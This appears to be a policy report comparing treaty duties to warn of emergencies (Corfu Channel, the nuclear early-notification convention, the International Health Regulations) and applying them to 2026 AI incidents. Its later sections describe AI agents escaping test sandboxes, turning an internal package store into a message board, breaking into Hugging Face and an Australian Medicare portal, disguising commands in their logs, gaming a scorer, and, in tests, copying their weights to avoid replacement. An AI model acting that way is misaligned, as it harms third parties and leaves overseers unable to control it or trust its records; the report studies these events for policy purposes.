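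## Emergency notification in other treaties

States have used Article 17 too rarely to show whether a duty to warn works. The duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks have longer records, and both took their present form after a government delayed telling other countries about an emergency. A general rule of international law also requires a State that knows of a danger to others to warn them, even if it has joined no treaty on the subject.

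### The general duty to warn

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between States, never found out who had laid the mines. Its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) still held Albania responsible because it had known of the minefield in its waters and had warned nobody. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity".

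Albania said it had not known about the mines. The Court accepted that controlling a stretch of water does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But it held that a State cannot simply plead ignorance, and that the victim, which has no access to the other State's territory, may rely on circumstantial evidence if this leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The evidence here was strong. Albania had been watching the strait closely for months, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines must have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts sent a boat without lights past the coast on a moonless night, and observers on the shore saw and heard it clearly.

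The Court also considered how much time Albania had to give a warning. If the mines had been laid the night before, a general notice to all shipping might have been impossible. But Albanian lookouts reported the warships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion, which was long enough to signal to them. The judgment therefore supports a duty to give whatever warning the time allows, even if a fuller one is impossible.

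The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cites the Corfu Channel case as support for a duty to notify other States of environmental risks. This extension of the ruling is not obvious, because Albania knew of mines that could kill people who were about to sail into them, whereas an escaped salmon threatens wildlife, perhaps over several years.

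The Commission's article on emergencies, also numbered 17, requires the State of origin to notify the State likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" it has. According to the commentary, "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency. A separate article requires contingency plans, which the Protocol does not. Another allows a State to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but the commentary describes this as an exception to the rules on planned activities and public information and does not mention the emergency rule. A State would therefore have a weak case for withholding facts in an emergency on grounds of secrecy.

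These articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them in 2001 (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023). The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. They bind States only where they reflect customary law, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences.

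The emergency rule probably reflects customary law, because many other texts repeat it. Principle 18 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which InforMEA's *notification obligation* reproduces, requires immediate notice of emergencies likely to produce "sudden harmful effects" on another State's environment. A storm that frees 12,000 fish might qualify, but the spread of a modified gene through wild grass over several seasons would be hard to call sudden.

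The Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, also covers slower dangers if they are grave. Under Article 14, the State of origin must warn the States at risk and "initiate action to prevent or minimize" the danger. If the escaped salmon threatened to wipe out a wild population across the border, the neighbour could cite the Convention to demand help, such as boats, as well as information, but the Convention's qualified wording would leave the State of origin some room to refuse.

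The International Court of Justice has since said more about planned activities than about emergencies. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged a shared river without notifying it, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had built a road along the bank. The *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) set out the duty in steps. A State must first find out whether its plan risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the State must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the State must notify and consult its neighbour where that is needed to decide on preventive measures. Nicaragua's dredging carried no such risk, so Nicaragua had no duty to notify.

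Because Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the road beforehand, the International Court of Justice (2015) saw no need to examine whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. The Court found no violation of Article 14 of the Convention. A State that skips the assessment may therefore breach that duty but avoid a separate finding that it failed to give warning. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay on the ruling published by the European Society of International Law, describes the earlier understanding that States could breach these procedural duties independently of the duty to prevent harm, and suggests that the ruling made this less clear.

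The 2015 ruling does not weaken the duty in an emergency, since nobody carries out an impact assessment during an escape. The Court returned to notification in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the opinion treats notification and consultation as part of the care that States must take to prevent environmental harm. That supports the general duty, but unlike the nuclear and health treaties, the opinion does not provide a contact point for urgent news or a list of what to report.

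### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, found radioactive material on a worker's shoes. They first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at 21:00 that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

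The delay mattered because stable iodine, one of the main protective measures, works best when people take it shortly before or within a few hours of exposure. Poland learned of the radiation from its own monitoring stations on 28 April and began giving out iodine on the evening of the 29th. It eventually gave iodine to more than 10 million children. A Soviet warning on the 26th could have given Poland about two more days to prepare.

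Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The Soviet Union joined in 1986. The United States, which is not a party to the Cartagena Protocol, joined in 1988.

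The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, sets a lower threshold for notification than the Protocol. It covers accidents in which a release of radioactive material has happened or is likely, if the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Under the Protocol, significant harm must be "likely". The nuclear duty also arises "in the event of an accident", with no mention of what the government knows. A government can't report an accident it hasn't heard of, but this wording would make it harder to use ignorance as a defence.

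The convention divides the warning into two messages. The State must "forthwith" notify the affected States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, of the accident's nature and time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" send the details that it has:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved
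- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity, composition and height
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time

The notifying State must also keep this information up to date. A ministry has little excuse to wait, because the first message needs only a few facts. Article 17 of the Protocol does not divide the warning into a first message and later information.

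The contact arrangements are also stronger. Every party and the IAEA must have a point of contact that is available continuously, and the IAEA keeps the list current. The IAEA must immediately pass on any notification to the parties, its member States and other States that may be affected. A government that is unsure where the wind will carry radioactive material can therefore reach all of them with one message to the IAEA.

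The convention does not give the IAEA power to demand information from a State that stays silent. A party that sends details of an accident must respond promptly to an affected party's questions, as far as is reasonably practicable, but this duty does not apply to a party that denies having had an accident. The affected State can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, unless the other State has opted out of these procedures, but the radioactive cloud will have passed long before then.

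The convention has had only one major test. Japan began sending the IAEA information about the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the day of the earthquake, 11 March 2011, and later said it had made these reports under the convention. On 4 April, the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for water that was far more radioactive. South Korea complained that Japan had not told it beforehand. Japan held that the discharge did not threaten significant harm abroad. As under the Protocol, the State of origin was the first to judge whether other countries could be harmed.

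In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No State reported an accident. In 2019 Olivier Masson of France's radiation protection institute and about 70 colleagues published more than a thousand measurements in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that the ruthenium had come from the southern Urals, most likely from the Mayak plant, which reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied this. Levels in the rest of Europe were far too low to hurt anyone, so even if the source was Mayak, Russia could have argued that it owed no notice because the release had no safety significance abroad.

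Other countries' instruments detected both the Chernobyl accident and the ruthenium cloud. Radioactivity is unusually easy to detect, since an air filter can pick up traces from thousands of kilometres away and the mix of substances often indicates the kind of source. This probably gives governments a stronger reason to report a serious accident than the convention's wording does, because other countries will find out within days. But the ruthenium case shows that easy detection does not ensure that a State will admit to a smaller accident. Modified salmon do not trigger such instruments, so a State that fails to report them is much less likely to be found out.

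### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the main treaty on the international spread of disease. They bind 196 countries, and the World Health Organization (WHO) administers them. Until 2007 they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new and dangerous pneumonia, later called SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it. China reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, almost three months after the first known case and a day after WHO had asked about rumours. SARS killed about 770 people in several countries. Governments adopted much broader regulations in 2005, which entered into force in June 2007.

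The new regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a test for any event, including a chemical or radiological one. Officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The State must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus or a new type of human influenza.

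Suppose that a district hospital treats nine people for a pneumonia that no test can identify. The patients all know each other, and two have died. The event is clearly unusual and arguably serious, and those two answers are enough to require the State to notify WHO, even if nobody yet knows whether the disease can spread abroad. Under Article 17 of the Protocol, officials who could not say whether harm abroad was likely might well notify no one. The fourth question is odd but useful, because a government that fears a travel ban already has one of the two answers that create the duty to report.

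The regulations also set deadlines. A government should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours of receiving it at national level, and it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, which makes about three days in all. The deadlines don't cover the time a hospital's report takes to reach the national government, so they help least where local reporting is poor.

WHO can act on unofficial reports, such as a newspaper article or a message from a doctor, without waiting for the government to notify it. WHO has said that more than 60 per cent of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. It can ask the government to verify a report, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer to work together on the event, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it. Any country that finds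 evidence of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller, must also tell WHO within 24 hours.

WHO's power to request information has limits, as Covid-19 showed. According to WHO's published timeline, its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December 2019. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, apparently after the 24-hour limit. WHO could do little about the delay, since the regulations contain no penalties. It can embarrass a government, though. In September 2019 it announced publicly that Tanzania had not shared clinical data on suspected Ebola cases despite repeated requests. Tanzania said it had no Ebola.

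Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes entered into force on 19 September 2025, except for countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. They require each country to name a national authority to coordinate the work. They also include commitments to more financial help and fairer access to medical products. The four questions and the 24-hour limits remain the core of the system. The amendments do not compensate countries for losses from reporting an outbreak.

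### How quickly countries report outbreaks

Researchers have measured delays for disease outbreaks in a way that was not possible for the few nuclear accidents. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emily Chan and colleagues examined WHO's public record of outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. They estimated when each outbreak started and found the dates when it was discovered and when the public first heard of it.

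The delays shrank over the period. The chance that someone would discover a still-hidden outbreak on a given day rose by 7.3 per cent a year (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 11.0), and the equivalent rate for public communication rose by 6.2 per cent a year. But most of the period came before the new regulations took effect in 2007, and the internet was spreading news faster everywhere at the same time. The study is therefore good evidence that reporting improved, but it does little to show that a legal duty was the cause. It also measured when the public heard of an outbreak, which may be before or after a government told WHO.

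In a later study, published in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2020, Benido Impouma and colleagues at WHO's regional office for Africa examined 296 outbreaks that African countries had reported between 2017 and 2019. The time from the start of an outbreak to its detection fell over the three years, but the time to notification rose, even though the 24-hour rule was in force throughout. Only 232 of the outbreaks had usable notification dates, and three years is a short period for a trend, but the result suggests that faster detection does not automatically bring faster notification.

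Detection often causes the longer delay, though. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Aaron Bochner and colleagues checked 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against a target of seven days to detect the event, one day to notify the responsible health authority and seven days to begin an effective response. About half of the events met the target for detection, and about seven in ten met the target for notification. This notification was domestic, so the study doesn't cover the step from government to WHO. Detection was also slow in the West African Ebola epidemic. The first known patient, a small child in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013, but Guinea didn't notify WHO until March 2014, mainly because nobody had recognised the disease before then.

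None of these studies compares countries that had a duty to notify with similar countries that did not, so they cannot show how much later governments would have reported without the regulations. Such a comparison is hardly possible when nearly every country has joined. The studies do show that delays of weeks can occur even with a 24-hour deadline, because the 24-hour period starts late.

### What South Africa's warning cost it

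On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new Covid-19 variant. Its scientists had found the variant within about two weeks of the earliest known samples, and scientists in neighbouring Botswana had found it too. On the evening of 25 November the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced a ban, starting on 29 November, on most travellers from eight countries in the region. Dozens of other governments imposed travel restrictions within the week.

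South Africa's foreign ministry said that the travel bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced gene sequencing. The bans also applied to neighbours such as Malawi, which had not yet reported a case of the variant. South African scientists warned that, with fewer flights arriving, they might run out of the chemicals they needed to keep tracking the variant.

Omicron had already left southern Africa when governments imposed the bans. On 30 November the Dutch health institute announced that it had found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa gave its warning. Governments still had a reason to slow its spread, because nobody yet knew how dangerous it was and even a week's delay could have allowed more people to get a booster vaccine. The United Kingdom lifted its ban on 15 December because Omicron was spreading at home, and the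 United States lifted its own on 31 December.

The health regulations are supposed to protect a country in this position. A government may go beyond WHO's advice only if its measures restrict traffic no more than reasonably available alternatives would. If the measures interfere significantly with travel or trade, the government must give WHO its scientific reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot make it do so. Governments had ignored WHO's advice before, during the West African Ebola epidemic. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that about 30 per cent of countries went beyond or disregarded its recommendations on travel, most of them by barring people who had recently been in the affected countries.

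Omicron is strong evidence that an honest warning can harm the country that gives it, but weaker evidence that this harm stops governments from warning. South Africa and Botswana continued to report new variants in 2022. But South Africa had reasons to report that many countries lack, including scientists who routinely shared virus sequences in an international database and a good scientific reputation to protect. Officials elsewhere may have become less willing to report, which would be hard to detect because a decision to say nothing leaves little evidence.

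The fear predates 2021. In 2000, also in WHO's *Bulletin*, Richard Cash and Vasant Narasimhan argued that developing countries that report outbreaks often gain little and suffer heavy economic losses. They discussed Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic and India's 1994 plague outbreak. The plague killed fewer than 60 people, but airlines cancelled flights, some countries stopped importing Indian food, and estimates put the losses at well over $1 billion. Because the losses were out of proportion to the danger, a finance minister who remembered them would have had reason to hope the next outbreak stayed out of the news.

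### The three duties side by side

| | Cartagena Protocol, Article 17 | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A known release that may cross a border, with significant harm likely | An accident whose release may cross a border and could matter for safety abroad | Two of four questions answered yes, or one case of a listed disease |
| Clock | As soon as the Party knows | Forthwith, with details promptly afterwards | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify |
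| Recipient | Affected States, the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations | Affected States and the IAEA, which informs other States | WHO, which informs other States |
| Outside verification | None | None in the convention, though other countries can detect the release | WHO can use unofficial reports and ask for a reply within 24 hours |
| Protection for the notifier | Confidentiality for some business information | Some information can go out in confidence | Limits on travel and trade measures, which WHO cannot enforce |

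The health regulations are the best designed of the three, mainly because they let WHO press a government for information (fourth row). A deadline in hours is useful, but China's reply in January 2020 suggests that a government under pressure may miss it. WHO was able to press for that reply only because somebody else had already published the news. The nuclear convention gives the IAEA no comparable power and depends on neighbouring States' radiation detectors, which its drafters did not need to mention. Under Article 17 of the Protocol, no institution can ask questions, and a neighbour has no easy way to notice the danger by itself.

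The Parties to the Protocol could copy part of this with few resources. If they gave its Secretariat the task, it could collect newspaper reports and scientific papers about escaped organisms and ask the government concerned whether they were true. It could have asked about the glowing zebrafish in Brazil and the oilseed rape beside Swiss railway tracks, though both governments might have answered that they had no duty to warn anyone. The Secretariat would still have missed any escape that no journalist or scientist had noticed.

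Protection for the notifier is harder to copy, because it has not worked even under the health regulations. A country that reports modified plants near its wheat fields may lose export contracts within days, and the buyers who cancel are often private companies that no notification treaty binds. Help with the response might offset some of the loss. A second nuclear convention, adopted on the same day in 1986, allows a State to ask other States and the IAEA for assistance after an accident, and WHO sends experts and supplies to countries that report outbreaks. For a poor country with a dangerous outbreak, that help can be worth more than delaying the report by a few weeks, but a rich country with an embarrassing but minor escape has less to gain from it.

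## Self-copying and escaped AI systems: what has happened and who was told

An AI agent can break into a computer in another country while its model keeps running on the developer's own machines. OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They sent commands to the company's servers from OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's August technical report describes no working copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers.

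Whether a system has copied itself onto another party's computer matters most when somebody tries to stop it. OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting down the runs, because it controlled the computers they ran on. A working copy elsewhere would keep running after the shutdown, and the developer might not know where it was.

To copy itself, a system has to obtain its model weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start the model there and keep it running. The weights file for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers in the file), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The largest file for which OpenAI gave a size in its account of the July attack was 731 megabytes, about 190 times smaller. But some developers publish their models' weights, and a system built on one of these open models can download its own weights.

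Some of the July events fall between remote control and self-copying. On 11 July an agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers. The program, which checked for new commands every five seconds, then spread to more servers. It contained no part of the model, so the AI system controlling it did not spread with it.

Agents also left a stolen signing key and some code in a storage area for later agents to use. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. An escape can therefore continue across runs, and even across models, without anyone copying weights.

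### What tests of self-copying have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has done some of the most detailed work on self-copying. In April 2025 Sid Black and colleagues there published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying out model weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time.

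The researchers tested five models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. These scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model can score above 50 per cent even if it fails most attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50 per cent when *p* is only 6.7 per cent, or about one success in 15 attempts.

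The tasks also test the abilities separately, and a real attempt at self-copying would need all of them. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages and gets one try at each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Retries would raise that chance, but on a real network a failed try might alert somebody.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

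These results are already old. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working passwords, took control of cloud servers and moved private files out of an unsuspecting company. RepliBench includes these abilities among the components of self-copying, and the agents used them on real systems that people were defending. This doesn't show that the agents could have copied themselves, since nobody has reported that they obtained any weights. But it makes the institute's comment about real-world conditions less reassuring than it was in 2025.

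Tests on open models have gone further, because the model does not need to steal its weights. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 had set up a separate working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had done so in 9 of 10. The researchers had told the systems to replicate and given them software to help, and the weights were already stored on the machine where the copying took place. This is decent evidence that the last technical step is not very hard, though it is only weak evidence about an escape across the internet. A 2026 study from Toronto also described a self-spreading program run on open models.

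In late 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave several models a strong goal and let them discover that their developers planned to replace them. Although no one had told them to, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The weights were fake and the situation was contrived, so the test shows that such attempts are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

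### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no access to the internet or to each other.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents discussed them through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they had turned into a message board. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

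Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They estimated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers was less useful because they had already found a way to work them out.

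OpenAI gives the order of events in detail:

- **8 July.** Agents reached the public internet.
- **9 July.** They took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and later used it as a base for the attack.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' passwords or access keys in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
- **11 July.** Agents made a Hugging Face server reveal secret keys, and later made it run their commands.
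- **12–13 July.** They gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded private code. In all they ran commands on 41 servers.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

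On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to suspect its own models came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in its research systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and announced this on 21 July.

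OpenAI therefore found out partly by luck. The alert came six days after the agents' attack on Hugging Face, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later, or from Hugging Face.

Neither OpenAI nor METR has reported any self-copying, but neither has published a clear finding that there was none. METR's review covered 26 June to 13 July and focused mainly on the last week of that period. It left out 19 July, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the models most involved, which would be a sensible precaution whether or not an agent had come close to accessing them.

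Investigators also cannot be sure how far to rely on the agents' records. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. The cases were small and fairly easy to spot. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate these records had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may be about different sets of logs. Even so, a developer that warns others about what its agent did abroad may be relying on a record that the agent has changed.

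In her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal forecast that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation would run on the developer's own computers, so it would not count as self-copying in the sense used here, and there might be no outside victim to notice it.

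### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI itself describes three.

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. That same day, agents on another project used access keys belonging to Hugging Face users to write files to the site, and set up a small program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Even so, this was an AI escape, because agents had used other people's accounts on an outside company's computers. If the team had investigated what it saw, it might have found this too, and Hugging Face could have had a warning roughly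 six weeks before the attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

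The third case shows that OpenAI could warn an outside company quickly. On 6 July, one day after finding the damage, it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had used. Security teams have long reported flaws to software makers, usually through a known address and in an accepted format. They have much less experience telling an outside organisation that their own AI system has broken into its computers.

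These events also make it hard to say when OpenAI "knew". Somebody at the company knew by late May that agents were getting onto the internet, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what was happening until July. News can reach an organisation without reaching the office that should act on it, and the fisheries ministry in the salmon example had a similar problem.

### The Medicare portal

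About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, is responsible for the site. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines, and when the site denied it access to some information, it found a way around the restriction.

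Press accounts differ on several of the dates. The best evidence is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline.

Some of the disagreement comes from time zones. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am Canberra time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States and in UTC. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 18 June and counts 84 days to OpenAI's notice on 10 September, but 10 September is the Australian date. If both dates are Australian, the gap is 83 days.

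The date OpenAI found the breach is harder to settle. "By 12 August" is the safest date, because the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then. TechRadar gives 11 August, and both could be right, again because of the time difference. A later TechRadar article, *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, gives mid-August in one place and July in another. July is probably a mistake. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it started after the Hugging Face attack in July, so the writer may have confused the start of the review with the discovery of the breach.

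OpenAI reported no self-copying here either. It notified Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, deleted anything or "established ongoing access". A working copy of the model on the server would have been a form of ongoing access, so this finding comes closer to ruling out self-copying than anything OpenAI has published about Hugging Face, although the company was assessing its own model.

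The agent also contacted other Australian sites, and the government reassured the public about these contacts before it had all the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said at first that contacts with three of the sites, two on health and one on crime statistics, appeared to be "entirely normal". According to later accounts, the Medicare agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI also said that agents had found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in the state of Victoria and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. Another model had sent specially written queries to a New South Wales service on the history of bushfires and worked out details of its database that were not meant to be public.

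### Where the warning went

Several reports said OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. In *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published by Gulf News, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had sent an email "just to the public mailbox".

OpenAI sent its report to an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public, such as independent security researchers, who find a weakness in its systems. That was a sensible place to report a software flaw, and much better than a general enquiries desk. But OpenAI's own model had already used the flaw to break in, and an official sorting through tip-offs might not expect news of that kind.

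Someone who read only the opening lines of OpenAI's email could have taken it for a routine report from a helpful outsider. OpenAI began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". It recommended an investigation, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and signed off with "Best". OpenAI did explain in the email what the model had done, so it did not hide the break-in.

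OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, at 2.12 pm on Friday, during a daily check of the inbox, and began to assess it. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

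The government therefore caused part of the delay in September. Either a phone call to a senior official or an inbox monitored at night would probably have saved several days. But OpenAI had already caused a longer delay by holding the information for about a month.

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

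### Disclosures by other companies

Other developers have had escapes too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model, Mythos 5, had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Like the control program on Hugging Face's servers, such a package can spread to many computers without copying the model.

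At least three months passed between the start of those tests and the public disclosure. That figure doesn't show when the three organisations were told, or how long Anthropic had known, so it can't be compared directly with the delays in the OpenAI cases. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. In October the company disclosed test submissions to live government and police websites. Such submissions may not damage a website, but they can waste the time of officials who think they are real.

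Google and Meta have disclosed breaches as well. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports secondhand that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three companies during a cyber security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests in April. OpenAI revealed six further cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents in September, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

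None of these companies appears to have reported a model that set up a working copy of itself on an outside computer. This is only moderately reassuring, because most of the evidence comes from developers examining their own systems, and their reports would not include a copy that nobody had found.

### Slow to notice and slow to tell

A warning may come late because the developer does not know what its system has done, or because it knows but does not disclose it. The table separates these two causes for the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach. Dates for Hugging Face are in UTC, and dates for Medicare are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

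| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the act | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Developer knew | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected party told | 20 July | 10 September |
| Channel | Direct contact between the companies | Email to an inbox for security tip-offs |
| Affected party read the message | 20 July | 11 September |
| Public announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the Prime Minister |
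| Delay in detecting | About 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| Delay in telling | Less than 36 hours after the alert | At least 29 days |
| Self-copying | None reported | None reported |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to notice the incident, but once it did, it quickly contacted Hugging Face, while still unsure what had happened. The two companies established the connection by comparing their findings. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow at both detection and notification, and detection took longer.

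According to ITPro, OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some merit, because the Medicare breach was one finding in an enormous review, the agent had finished weeks earlier, and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. Hugging Face, by contrast, was dealing with an ongoing emergency that it had already made public.

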